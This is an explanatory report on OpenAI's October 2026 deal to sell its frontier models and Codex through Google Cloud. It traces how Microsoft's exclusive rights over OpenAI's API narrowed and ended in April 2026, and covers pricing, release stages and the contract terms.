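# OpenAI's models and Codex on Google Cloud: the October 2026 deal and the end of Microsoft's exclusivity

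## What does a reader need to know about the companies and how AI models are sold?

On 21 October 2026, OpenAI and Google Cloud announced that Google Cloud would sell OpenAI's most capable models and its coding agent, Codex, to business customers. Google competes directly with OpenAI through its own Gemini models. The deal was possible because Microsoft, for years the only cloud company with the right to sell OpenAI's most capable models, had given up its exclusivity in April 2026.

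A cloud company rents out computers, storage and software from its own data centres, and its customers use them over the internet. The largest are called *hyperscalers*, which in this report means Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. A *frontier model* is one of a developer's most capable current models. OpenAI sells access to its frontier models but keeps their weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) to itself.

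### The four companies

OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Its founders set it up in 2015, partly to counter the concentration of AI research at companies such as Google, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI模型将登陆谷歌云，覆盖三大云服务商* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC report. In 2017 Google employees published the paper on the transformer, the design today's language models are built on, but OpenAI turned it into a mass product. By October 2026 OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.4 trillion and aiming for a stock market listing.

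Google, part of Alphabet, competes with OpenAI in AI models and in search. Google Cloud, its business of renting computing to other companies, was growing at about 82% a year in the second quarter of 2026, against 42% for Microsoft's cloud and 37% for Amazon's, its two larger competitors, according to figures relayed by 凤凰网. The position of Google's Gemini models among business buyers looked weaker. The same report cites data from Ramp, which issues corporate credit cards, in which most business spending on AI goes to OpenAI and to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. However, Ramp's data may well miss models that a company buys as part of a large cloud bill.

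Microsoft is OpenAI's shareholder, cloud provider and oldest reseller. It invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 (Ars Technica, *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, 2026). Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reported from Microsoft's quarterly filing that OpenAI brought the company $10 billion in revenue in the three months to 30 September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total. Microsoft is still OpenAI's "primary cloud partner" now that exclusivity has ended, and OpenAI's products normally ship first on Azure.

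Amazon owns AWS, the largest of the three clouds, and sells models from several developers through its Amazon Bedrock service. The day after Microsoft's exclusivity ended, Amazon announced plans to host OpenAI's models. It had agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, according to Marketing Edge, a trade site.

Amazon is investing in OpenAI and has also backed Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor. Google has backed Anthropic too, while building Gemini to compete with it. Because the industry isn't divided into two or three camps, each with its own cloud and its own model, Google's decision to sell a competitor's models is less strange than it would be in most other industries.

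### Buying from the developer or through a cloud

A business uses a frontier model by sending it a request, such as a document with a question about it, and getting back an answer. The model runs on another company's machines, and the business does not receive a copy. Running a trained model is called *inference*, while *training* is the process that produces the model. Requests are sent through an *API* (application programming interface), a fixed format for exchanges between programs. Prices usually depend on the number of tokens, the word fragments that a model takes in and produces.

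The business can buy this service directly from OpenAI. It signs OpenAI's contract, its programs send requests to OpenAI's API, and OpenAI bills it. Or it can buy through a cloud company, which lists the model among its own services and adds the usage to its invoice. The business can then manage permission to use the model with the same controls it already uses for everything else it keeps with that cloud company.

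The cloud version of a model can matter to a customer even if the model itself is the same. Suppose an insurer keeps ten years of claims files on Google Cloud. Its security staff have spent years deciding which employees and programs may open which files, and its auditors have approved the result. The insurer now wants a program that reads each new claim, compares it with similar old ones and drafts a reply, and its engineers have found that an OpenAI model does this best.

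Before October 2026, the insurer could have bought access to the model from OpenAI or another cloud. Either way, it would have had to vet the supplier (unless it already used that supplier), manage a second set of passwords and permissions, and review again what happens to claimants' medical details once they leave Google's systems. Moving the claims files to Azure to be near the model would have been far more work than writing the program. When Google Cloud itself sells the model, the insurer can leave the files where they are and extend its existing arrangements. OpenAI makes this argument particularly for regulated industries, where a company must control who can access sensitive data and how it is used.

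Pogorelec (2026), in *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI*, points out that customers must still establish who can access company information, how the system records activity, and what happens to the data after the model processes a request. A familiar supplier makes these questions easier for the insurer to ask.

Buying models through a cloud company can also save money. Large customers often sign a *spend commitment*, a promise to spend at least a certain amount with a cloud company over a period, usually in return for a discount. Suppose the insurer has promised to spend $30 million with Google Cloud over three years, is on course to spend only $27 million on ordinary cloud services, and must pay any shortfall. It also expects to use $3 million worth of OpenAI's models. If it buys them directly from OpenAI, it pays $33 million in total, because it still owes Google the $3 million shortfall.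 If it buys them through Google Cloud and the purchase counts towards the commitment, it pays $30 million.

Counting a purchase towards a commitment in this way is called *drawdown*. OpenAI explicitly offers it in a passage of its announcement that Slashdot's *OpenAI Models Are Now On All Three Major US Cloud Platforms* (2026) reproduces. The saving in the example depends on the insurer otherwise falling short of its commitment. An insurer that was going to reach $30 million anyway would save nothing at the time, though it might use the extra spending to negotiate a better discount at renewal. A small company with no commitment and little data in any cloud may have no reason to buy through a reseller instead of directly from OpenAI.

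People who say that many buyers resemble the insurer tend to have something to sell. According to *OpenAI brings its frontier models to rival Google Cloud* (Fried, 2026), Matt Garman, the head of AWS, said in April that customers had long wanted to run OpenAI's models where their applications and data already were. Mike Leone, an analyst at the research firm Moor Insights & Strategy, told Fried much the same about Google's customers. Fried also notes that neither Amazon nor OpenAI has published how much additional business the AWS arrangement produced.

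Anthropic's revenue figures are better evidence. Anthropic sold through the Amazon and Google clouds well before OpenAI could. *OpenAI to sell its top models on Google Cloud* (Hu, 2026) reports that 47% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came that way, citing a Reuters review of the company's filing for a stock market listing. Nearly half of a leading developer's revenue is hard to put down to salesmanship, although OpenAI's customers may not behave like Anthropic's, and some of those buyers would presumably have gone to Anthropic directly if they had had to.

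### What a cloud company's catalogue contains

Each hyperscaler lists the models it sells in a *model catalogue*. Google Cloud's is called Model Garden and includes both Google's own models and those of other developers. In 2023, The Decoder reported that Google had added Meta's Llama 2 and Anthropic's Claude 2 and that the catalogue held more than 100 models. Amazon and Microsoft also offered models from several developers by then. Of the three, only Microsoft could sell OpenAI's GPT models, so Google's and Amazon's catalogues lacked them.

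Model Garden already had two OpenAI models before October 2026, gpt-oss 120B and gpt-oss 20B. These are *open-weight* models, which means OpenAI has published the weights, and the licence lets anyone run them, so Google needed no special deal with OpenAI to offer them. They are smaller and less capable than the frontier models, but their entries illustrate what a customer finds in a catalogue.

Google Cloud's *OpenAI models*, a page of technical documentation, describes two ways to use the models. The customer can open a model's page in Model Garden, enable it, and deploy a copy for its own use. Or it can use a managed API, where Google keeps the model running and the customer's program sends requests to a Google address, naming the model it wants. The page also lists the regions where each model is available and how much text it can handle at once, which is 131,072 tokens for both of the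 models it covers. An insurer whose regulator restricts where claims data may go would check the regions first. Only managed access makes sense for frontier models, because OpenAI does not release their weights.

Customers choose an OpenAI model in the Model Garden catalogue and buy it through the *Google Cloud Marketplace*, a store that sells other companies' products and charges them to the customer's Google bill. Most of these products are unrelated to AI.

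OpenAI and Google also planned to offer the models inside finished products, and the coverage often mentions three. *Codex* is OpenAI's coding agent, a program that reads, writes and tests code by calling an OpenAI model repeatedly until the task is done. *Antigravity* is Google's software development environment, built around similar coding agents. The *Gemini Agent* is Google's assistant for office work. Kurian (2026), the chief executive of Google Cloud, introduced it in his keynote, *Gemini at Work 2026*, on 8 October, less than two weeks before the OpenAI announcement. He presented it as a single agent that answers questions, does knowledge work, makes images, and writes and runs code.

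When a cloud company announces that it "offers" a model, who can use it and for what depends on the stage of release. In a *private preview*, the cloud company admits selected customers before the product is open to everyone. OpenAI's models began at this stage on Google Cloud. Approved customers could use them for development and internal testing but not in production, meaning in the systems that run their business, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Frontier Models Join Google Cloud's Model Garden in Limited Preview* (2026). If Google admitted the insurer, it could try its program on old claims, but it could not let the program answer a policyholder until *general availability*, the stage at which any eligible customer can buy the product and rely on it in production. In October the companies promised general availability within weeks.

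### Selling OpenAI's models and renting computers to OpenAI

OpenAI was already a Google Cloud customer before the October announcement. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI taps Google Cloud to access much-needed GPUs for ChatGPT* (2025) reported that OpenAI, which was short of GPUs, the chips on which most AI models run, added Google Cloud to its list of computing suppliers in July 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI expands cloud partnerships, taps Google for ChatGPT infrastructure in multiple countries* reported that OpenAI arranged to run ChatGPT and its API partly on Google's machines in the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom, alongside capacity from Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave.

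That was a *compute deal*, in which OpenAI paid Google to use its computers. The October 2026 agreement is a *distribution deal*, under which Google sells OpenAI's models to its own customers. Before that agreement, the only GPT models Google Cloud sold were open-weight ones. Readers can easily get the impression that it had sold the others since 2025, because news reports often call both agreements "cloud deals" or mention one while explaining the other.

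The two arrangements differ in who pays whom, though both can run on Google's machines. When someone in Oslo asks ChatGPT for a recipe, a chip in a Google data centre may compute the answer, but that person is OpenAI's customer, and OpenAI pays Google for the computing. When the insurer's program sends a claim to an OpenAI model through Model Garden, Google Cloud processes the request, and the insurer pays Google as its customer. Google then passes money on to OpenAI. Cloud companies usually keep a cut of such sales, as Hu notes.

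Microsoft was OpenAI's only data centre provider until January 2025, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will reportedly start using Google's cloud servers*. Its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models lasted until April 2026. This is why *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) reports that OpenAI already had deals with AWS and Google Cloud when Microsoft gave it permission that April to offer all its services on any cloud.

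The large sums in the coverage need the same care. In October 2025 OpenAI committed to spending $250 billion on Azure, as Marketing Edge reports. This is a spend commitment like the insurer's, but much larger and with OpenAI as the customer, and it doesn't measure how many businesses buy GPT models from Microsoft. Microsoft also recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, according to *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026). That total includes both OpenAI's *revenue share*, a fixed percentage of its revenue that it pays to Microsoft, and whatever else OpenAI buys from the company. It doesn't show how much Microsoft earns by selling OpenAI's models to its own customers.

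## What did OpenAI and Google announce, and what can customers use?

OpenAI and Google Cloud each published a post about the deal on 21 October 2026. OpenAI's post, *OpenAI models are coming to Google Cloud*, mainly explains why a business would want the models there. Google's post is the better guide to what customers got because it names the models and describes who could use them. Digital Matters' *OpenAI on Google Cloud Enters Private Preview as Anthropic-Run Claude Goes GA* (2026) quotes both posts.

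That day, Google began admitting selected business customers to a private preview of three OpenAI models. The rest of the announcement was about future plans. As of early December 2026, there was no clear evidence that the models were generally available.

### The three models

OpenAI sells its models under a version number and a name. The name shows a model's place in the range, and the number rises when OpenAI releases an improved version.

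GPT-6 Astra is the most capable of the three. Google recommends it for professional and research work, demanding coding, and computer use, in which a model operates ordinary software by reading the screen, clicking and typing. On Amazon's cloud, it accepts up to 1 million tokens of input, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). That is more than seven times the limit for the open-weight OpenAI models already in Google's Model Garden.

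Google describes GPT-6.1 Sol as having nearly Astra's intelligence at a lower cost, and GPT-6 Luna as a fast, cheap model for everyday work. Pogorelec reports that Michael Gerstenhaber, who heads product management for Gemini at Google Cloud, said customers could switch between models according to performance, response time and cost. Pogorelec's example is a customer-service assistant that sorts incoming messages with a cheap model and investigates complicated complaints with a more capable one. Similarly, the insurer from the earlier example could use Luna to sort new claims and Astra to read the disputed ones. The insurer would have to test Sol and Astra on its own files to find out whether Sol could replace Astra on most of those disputes, since the comparison between them comes from Google, which is selling the models.

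Sol was at version 6.1, while the more capable Astra was still at 6.0. Digital Matters reports that OpenAI pulled GPT-6.1 Astra, which left GPT-6 Astra as the version to sell.

Google doesn't seem to have received an older version of Astra than its competitors did. AWS had put GPT-6 Astra on general sale on 8 September, and *GPT-6 Astra, Sol, and Luna for production AI agents in Microsoft Foundry* (Moneypenny, 2026) presented the same version to Azure customers on 22 September. OpenAI's next Astra, in November, was version 6.2. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) treats GPT-6 Astra as its predecessor, which fits with version 6.1 never having come back.

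### What began in October and what the companies promised

Google wrote that the models were "rolling out now in private preview to select enterprise customers". Other businesses could request access through a form linked from OpenAI's post. Customers that Google admits can call the three models through Google's APIs. They can also connect Codex's desktop app or terminal version to Google, which then runs the model that Codex calls.

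EconoTimes reported that customers may not use the preview in production. Pogorelec's account doesn't mention this restriction, but customers should assume it applies unless Google confirms that it doesn't.

The restriction would affect a company such as Box, which stores and manages documents for other businesses. Yashodha Bhavnani, its vice-president of AI products, welcomed the deal, saying "we will be able to give customers access" to OpenAI's models through Google Cloud. Including a model in a service that Box sells is production use, so under the terms EconoTimes describes, Box could build and test the feature but would have to wait to release it.

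| Part of the announcement | Position on 21 October 2026 | What the companies promised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna through Google's APIs | Private preview for selected businesses | General availability "in the coming weeks" |
| Codex, with Google running the model | Part of the private preview | General availability, with no separate date |
| OpenAI models in Antigravity and the Gemini Agent | Not yet available | "Soon" |
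| Two further data protections, zero data retention and Confidential Compute | Not yet available | "Coming soon" |

None of these promises came with a date. Customers would be able to buy the models through Google Cloud in the "coming weeks", while Antigravity and the Gemini Agent would get them "soon", according to *OpenAI Brings Frontier Models and Codex to Google Cloud's Model Garden* (2026), a news item based on OpenAI's post. OpenAI wrote "the Gemini Agent", while Google wrote "Gemini for business". The two names probably refer to the same thing, but a customer that has bought a particular Gemini product should check that it is included before counting on it.

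Google had already accepted a competitor's models in Antigravity, its own coding product. It made Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 available there to its cloud customers in October, according to Morange's *What Google Cloud announced in AI this month*. The remaining work on the promised OpenAI models is therefore more likely to be technical or contractual than a matter of principle.

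### Headlines that ran ahead of the launch

On 21 October, a business could buy GPT-6 Astra for production use from AWS, and Microsoft was offering it for the same purpose on Azure. On Google Cloud, a business could only apply for a preview, subject to Google's approval. Slashdot's headline that OpenAI's models "are now on" all three major US clouds was therefore premature for the frontier models. For OpenAI's open-weight models it was not new, because Google Cloud had supported them since 2025.

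*OpenAI GPT models are coming to Google Antigravity 'soon'* (Schoon, 2026) had a more accurate headline, which kept the two timetables apart and put Google Cloud "in the coming weeks". Some reports slightly understated what was available. Fried gives the plan for general availability but doesn't mention the preview, so a reader wouldn't learn that some customers could already begin testing.

Google's own October recap is also unclear about availability. In it, Morange writes that Google Cloud is "now the only hyperscale cloud provider" with all three leading closed models, meaning Gemini, Claude and GPT. The recap labels one new Claude service as generally available and a Gemini product for governments as a preview, but it gives no release stage for OpenAI's models. A customer who read only this entry could easily conclude that GPT-6 Astra was on sale to everyone.

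Google's claim to be the only cloud offering all three model families is also less impressive than it sounds, because AWS already sold Claude and OpenAI's models and lacked only Gemini, which is Google's own. But once Google gives customers access to the OpenAI models, they can compare all three families without opening an account with another cloud.

### The position in early December 2026

There is no clear evidence that general availability had arrived by 5 December, more than six weeks after the companies promised it "in the coming weeks". The latest dated account of the preview, a Digital Matters article of 29 October, describes it as of 22 October, and Google's recap stops at the end of October.

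This is weak evidence that the models were still in preview. A cloud company can open a model to all customers and announce it only in its release notes, and the press may not report it, especially after covering the original announcement. Six weeks also fits the usual meaning of "the coming weeks", so it would be too early to call the promise broken. A business that needs an answer can check Google's release notes and the models' pages in Model Garden, or ask its Google sales representative.

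OpenAI released two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists them as available in ChatGPT Work (the part of ChatGPT for professional tasks), Codex and the company's own API. There is no clear evidence that Google Cloud offers either model.

GPT-6.2's availability in Codex doesn't make it available on Google Cloud. When a developer connects Codex to Google Cloud, Codex can use only the OpenAI models that Google runs. The two companies also use the word "preview" differently. OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 a preview in ChatGPT Work and the Codex desktop app, but any Plus or Pro subscriber can select it, according to Digital Matters' *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Google's preview requires an invitation.

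On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra beats its predecessor by 5.2 points and costs less than a third as much to run, according to OpenAI figures reported by Rojas. OpenAI cut the price per token by only 20%, so most of the saving must come from the model using fewer tokens. If the mix of input and output tokens stayed about the same, it used well under half as many.

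This makes the October list less attractive than it was when Google published it. If Google opens general availability with GPT-6 Astra and adds GPT-6.2 later, the insurer would have to choose in the meantime between a newer, cheaper model bought directly from OpenAI and an older one on Google Cloud that stays close to its claims files and counts towards its Google spend commitment. If Google adds both models at the same time, the insurer would only have to repeat some of the tests it ran during the preview.

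### What the companies did not disclose

Neither company published a price for the OpenAI models on Google Cloud, as Digital Matters notes, but OpenAI's own prices are a rough guide. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. That is 20% less than GPT-6 Astra, so the older model works out at $10 and $50. GPT-6.1 Sol and its successor both cost $2 and $10.

Suppose the insurer's program handles 100,000 claims a month, reading 20,000 tokens and writing 1,000 for each. At OpenAI's prices, GPT-6 Astra would cost $25,000 a month and GPT-6.1 Sol $5,000. Google might charge the same or add a markup for convenience. A 10% markup would add $2,500 a month on Astra, much less than the insurer could save by moving suitable claims to Sol. For most customers, the choice of model will probably matter more than Google's markup, but they can't confirm this until Google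 publishes its prices.

The companies also didn't name the regions where the models would run. Google publishes a list of regions for the open-weight models. Without one for the frontier models, an insurer that must keep medical details within one country can't tell whether it may use them, and joining the preview with real claims data would be risky.

OpenAI and Google also did not say at the announcement who operates the models day to day. Google wrote that they run on dedicated Google Cloud infrastructure, but one company can own the machines while another runs the software on them. For Claude, Google Cloud customers can choose a version that Google manages or, since 22 October, one that Anthropic manages, in which case they know that Anthropic processes their data. An auditor would want an equivalent statement for OpenAI's models, because the operator's employees could in principle access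 customers' requests.

Neither company said whether customers could pay with promotional or nonprofit credits, the free allowances that some start-ups and charities use for cloud services. Organisations that rely on these credits can't assume they will cover OpenAI's models.

Fried also doesn't report the financial terms between OpenAI and Google, including how much of each sale, if any, Google keeps. Without those terms, outsiders can't work out whether Google earns more when a customer picks Gemini or GPT-6 Astra, or how much revenue OpenAI gives up when a customer who would have bought directly goes through Google instead.

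## When and how did Microsoft's exclusivity end?

Microsoft's exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models ended on 27 April 2026, almost six months before OpenAI and Google announced their deal. Microsoft gave up the right in an amendment to its contract with OpenAI and got other terms in return.

Accounts disagree about when Microsoft's exclusivity ended because Microsoft had more than one kind. It was once the only cloud company that could supply OpenAI with computing power, and its Azure cloud was the only one that could run OpenAI's API. Microsoft lost its exclusivity on computing in stages during 2025 but kept its exclusivity on the API until April 2026.

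| Date | Which cloud companies could supply OpenAI's computing | Which clouds could run OpenAI's API |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft only | No exclusive sales right announced |
| January 2023 | Microsoft only | Azure only |
| January 2025 | Microsoft had first refusal on new capacity | Azure only |
| October 2025 | Any | Azure only until AGI, except for US national security customers |
| April 2026 | Any | Any, with new products normally on Azure first |

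### From the first investment to January 2025

The partnership began on 22 July 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion and OpenAI announced that Microsoft would become its "exclusive cloud provider" (OpenAI, 2019). OpenAI had used Azure since 2016 but had also worked with Google's cloud, according to GeekWire, so exclusivity meant giving up its choice of suppliers.

Microsoft's position in sales was weaker. Microsoft (2019) called itself OpenAI's "preferred partner" for bringing new technology to market, which did not rule out other partners. OpenAI also had little to sell. It said that it needed a lot of money for computing and that building a product was the obvious way to raise it, but that doing so would change its focus. It planned to license some of its technology instead.

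OpenAI limited that plan to its "pre-AGI technologies". *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is a loose term for AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. In 2019, OpenAI described it as a system that could master a field to world-expert level, and master more fields than any one person. OpenAI expected to build such a system and had promised to use it for everyone's benefit, so it had a reason not to sign it over to an investor in advance. The later contracts kept this idea in what became known as the *AGI clause*, under which some of Microsoft's rights would end once OpenAI reached AGI.

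In January 2023 Microsoft, which had already invested in OpenAI twice, announced a third, multibillion-dollar investment. Microsoft (2023) wrote that Azure would power all of OpenAI's research, products and API services. If every API request had to run on Azure, Amazon and Google couldn't run the models for their own customers, even if OpenAI wanted them to. Microsoft ran the models for its own customers through its Azure OpenAI Service.

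Two years later, OpenAI needed more computing capacity, and Microsoft (2025) announced on 21 January that it would replace its exclusive right to supply new capacity with a *right of first refusal*. OpenAI had to offer Microsoft the chance to supply any new capacity, and could go to Oracle or Google if Microsoft declined. Microsoft also allowed OpenAI to build its own capacity, mainly for research and training.

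heise online's *OpenAI may now also use cloud providers other than Microsoft* reported this as the end of Microsoft's role as exclusive cloud provider. For computing that was fair. But Microsoft's announcement also stated that the API remained exclusive to Azure, under a contract that ran through 2030. OpenAI could therefore rent Google's machines in the summer of 2025 while Google still had no right to sell GPT models from them.

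### October 2025 and the AGI clause

The companies rewrote the contract on 28 October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that also has a stated public purpose. Microsoft supported the change and held about 27% of the company afterward, a stake then worth roughly $135 billion. Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal, so OpenAI could rent computing from anyone without asking it first. OpenAI promised to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services.

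The sales terms changed much less. OpenAI (2025) confirmed that Microsoft kept exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and that Azure kept its exclusivity on the API, "until Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)". As an exception, OpenAI could now serve US national security customers through the API on any cloud. It could also develop products jointly with other companies. Those products could run anywhere, except for APIs, which had to run on Azure.

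Under the October terms, the AGI clause required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Until then, OpenAI alone could decide this, and Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration. Microsoft had grounds to worry, because OpenAI stood to gain commercially from announcing AGI and no accepted test existed that could have proved it wrong.

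The companies also reduced what Microsoft would lose if the panel confirmed AGI. Microsoft's exclusivity and OpenAI's revenue share payments would end, but Microsoft would keep access to the models through 2032, including any built after AGI. Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel confirmed AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

Neither company published the definition of AGI the panel would apply. Fortune gives OpenAI's public definition, a system that does most economically valuable cognitive tasks at least as well as a human, but the panel would have had to decide what "most" meant and how to measure it. So the exclusivity would end at an event with no set date, and the two companies had opposite interests in when that event came.

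This restructuring is often mistaken for the end of Microsoft's exclusivity. Jackson (2026), in *Could Microsoft sue OpenAI over $50bn AI deal with Amazon?*, wrote that Microsoft "lost exclusivity in October", though she added that it kept the clause routing API access through Azure. That clause was what mattered to a business choosing where to buy, because it meant that AWS and Google Cloud customers still couldn't get GPT models from their own cloud, apart from the open-weight ones, for another six months. The Google announcement also came in October, a year later, which makes the dates easier to confuse.

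### The dispute over Frontier

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Amazon announced a partnership (OpenAI, 2026) that tested how much the October terms allowed. Amazon would invest $50 billion in OpenAI, $15 billion at the start and the rest when certain conditions were met. AWS would become the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses that want to build and manage teams of AI agents.

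OpenAI and Amazon would also build what they called a Stateful Runtime Environment, to run on Amazon Bedrock. A *stateless* API keeps nothing between requests, so if the insurer from the earlier examples asks a model to summarise a claim and then asks a question about it, the insurer's program has to send the claim again with the question. A *stateful* service keeps the context. An agent running on it could follow one claim for three weeks, keep track of which letters it had read, and retain its permissions and its connections to the insurer's other software.

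OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement the same day that their contract had not changed. According to OpenAI (2026), Azure was still the exclusive cloud provider for stateless APIs, even for requests that arose from the Amazon partnership. OpenAI's own products, "including Frontier", would continue to run on Azure. The companies added that their agreements had always allowed collaborations like the one with Amazon.

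The announcements are consistent if read generously. *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS* reports that customers who bought Frontier from OpenAI would get it on Azure, while those who bought it from Amazon would get it on Bedrock. VentureBeat advised businesses to use Azure for standard requests, such as summaries and simple chat, and AWS for long-running agents with memory.

This division is hard to apply because an agent with a memory still works by calling a model repeatedly. When the insurer's agent opens a new letter on day nine, it has to send the letter to an OpenAI model and get an answer, which looks much like a stateless request. If the model runs on Azure for that step, the request complies with Microsoft's contract, but AWS is running only the machinery around the model. If the model runs on AWS, OpenAI and Amazon need to argue that the request is just an internal part of a product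 that isn't an API. The terms the companies had published did not settle whether that argument was right.

In March, the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was considering legal action against OpenAI and Amazon (Reuters, *Microsoft considers legal action over $50 billion Amazon-OpenAI cloud deal, FT reports*, 2026). The $50 billion is Amazon's investment in OpenAI, which separately committed to buying computing from Amazon. Microsoft executives thought the planned system wasn't feasible and would break the spirit of the contract, if not the letter, according to Reuters passages quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Considers Legal Action Over $50 Billion Amazon-OpenAI Cloud Deal* (2026).

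A Microsoft spokesperson repeated the sentence about stateless APIs and said the company was confident that OpenAI understood its legal obligation. The Financial Times also quoted an anonymous source who knew the company's thinking: "We will sue them if they breach it."

This is fairly weak evidence that a lawsuit was close. The companies were already trying to negotiate a settlement before Frontier's launch, and an anonymous threat is useful in a negotiation even if nobody means to carry it out. The phrase "if not the letter" also suggests that some people at Microsoft weren't sure of winning. Microsoft never sued, as Foley notes, and less than six weeks after the report, the companies changed the contract so that the dispute no longer mattered.

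### What the April amendment permits

Microsoft and OpenAI announced the amendment on 27 April 2026 in a joint statement of a few hundred words. The statement summarizes what each side agreed to, but the companies did not publish the contract, so readers have to guess at definitions and deadlines.

The most important change for Amazon and Google, and the one the Google deal relies on, is that OpenAI "can now serve all its products to customers across any cloud provider". By saying "all", the companies dropped the October distinction between APIs and other products, and with it the February distinction between stateless and stateful services, so an ordinary API request could now run on AWS or Google Cloud.

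Microsoft's permission, however, releases OpenAI only from its obligations to Microsoft. In February, OpenAI had promised Amazon that AWS would be the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier. If that promise still holds, Google can sell GPT-6 Astra and Codex but not Frontier. The October announcement with Google offered models and Codex but not Frontier, which is consistent with the promise still holding, though OpenAI and Google may have left Frontier out for other reasons.

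Microsoft's license to use OpenAI's intellectual property also became non-exclusive. Microsoft relies on this license to build OpenAI's models into products such as its Copilot assistants. OpenAI can now grant the same rights to other companies, but it isn't required to. Amazon and Google get only the rights in their own contracts with OpenAI, and neither company has published its contract.

Microsoft can no longer keep OpenAI's technology from competitors, but it can still use the models and products through 2032, the same year as in the October 2025 agreement. On an earnings call two days after the amendment, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called this access royalty-free and said the company planned to exploit it fully (Microsoft, 2026).

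The unchanged end date also shows that the amendment ended the exclusivity before it was due to expire. As of January 2025, the contract ran through 2030. From October 2025, the exclusivity was to last until the panel verified AGI, and the companies had announced no such verification by April. Without the amendment, Google would still have needed Microsoft's consent in October 2026 to sell OpenAI's models through an API.

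Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reported that, in exchange for its consent, Microsoft would stop paying OpenAI a share of its revenue from reselling OpenAI products.

### Testing "first on Azure" on a launch

Microsoft kept some advantages. In the joint statement, the companies call it OpenAI's "primary cloud partner" but do not define the phrase. It could mean that OpenAI buys more computing from Microsoft than from anyone else, or only that Microsoft gets new products first. The statement gives no minimum share of OpenAI's computing or sales.

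The promise about new products is more specific. Azure will get them before any other cloud, "unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support" the features they need. Taken literally, the "and" means OpenAI may launch elsewhere first only if Microsoft is both unable and unwilling to support the product. Several reports changed the "and" to "or", including Foley's ("unable or unwilling") and PPC Land's ("cannot or chooses not to"). CRN's *Microsoft, OpenAI Alter Partnership Terms, Revenue Share* keeps the "and". The copy on Microsoft's blog has the same wording as OpenAI's, so one company's typing error can't explain it.

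The difference could matter a great deal when a model launches. Suppose OpenAI finishes a new model on 1 March, and the model needs a kind of long-term memory that the cloud provider has to supply. AWS and Google Cloud already offer it.

If Azure has the model ready too, the clause barely restricts OpenAI. OpenAI could release the model to Azure customers at nine in the morning and to Google Cloud customers at ten, and still satisfy the requirement that Azure be first. The contract may require a longer lead, but the companies haven't announced one.

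Suppose Azure lacks the memory feature, but Microsoft wants to build it and expects to finish in June. Microsoft can't support the model yet, but it hasn't declined to. Read literally, the exception doesn't apply, and customers of all three clouds wait until June. If "and" means "or", Microsoft's inability is enough, and OpenAI can launch on AWS and Google Cloud in March. Three months is a long time in this market, where OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra in about that time.

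Finally, suppose Azure could run the model but Microsoft declines to host it, perhaps because it would rather use its scarce chips for its own products. Read literally, the exception again doesn't apply, because Microsoft is able to support the model. OpenAI would have to launch first on Azure, where Microsoft won't host the model, so it couldn't launch on any cloud. OpenAI seems unlikely to have agreed to that.

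A more sensible reading is that the clause applies when Microsoft can't currently support the product and decides not to build what is missing. It would then work much like the old right of first refusal, but for products instead of computing capacity. Microsoft would get a chance to make Azure ready, and OpenAI could go elsewhere if Microsoft passed. This is probably close to what the companies meant, but it leaves open how long Microsoft may take to decide and how long it may take to build the feature after agreeing to. In the example, the outcome depends on whether the contract gives Microsoft two weeks or four months.

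The companies also left "ship" undefined. It could mean a private preview for a few customers or general availability, and it may or may not cover a release through OpenAI's own API. The release dates for GPT-6 Astra do little to clarify the term. AWS made the model generally available two weeks before Microsoft's post presenting it to Azure customers, but Azure may have had it before then. The Google preview came after both, so it raised no question under this clause.

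### The revenue share and what remains of the AGI clause

Before April, OpenAI paid Microsoft a share of its revenue, and Microsoft paid OpenAI a share of what it earned by reselling OpenAI's products, such as GPT models on Azure. The amendment ended Microsoft's payments. The companies did not disclose the percentage Microsoft had paid, so outsiders can't tell from the statement how much it saved.

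OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "at the same percentage but subject to a total cap". Ars Technica puts the percentage at 20. The companies did not publish the cap, but Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports* (2026) puts it at $38 billion, based on one unnamed person with knowledge of the arrangement. The Information reported that OpenAI might have paid as much as $135 billion through 2030 without a cap, so the amendment could save it $97 billion.

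At 20%, OpenAI would reach a $38 billion cap after earning $190 billion of revenue that counts towards the share. The uncapped figure of $135 billion assumes $675 billion of such revenue by the end of 2030. The saving therefore depends partly on very fast growth, and would fall to zero if OpenAI earned only $190 billion of such revenue in the period.

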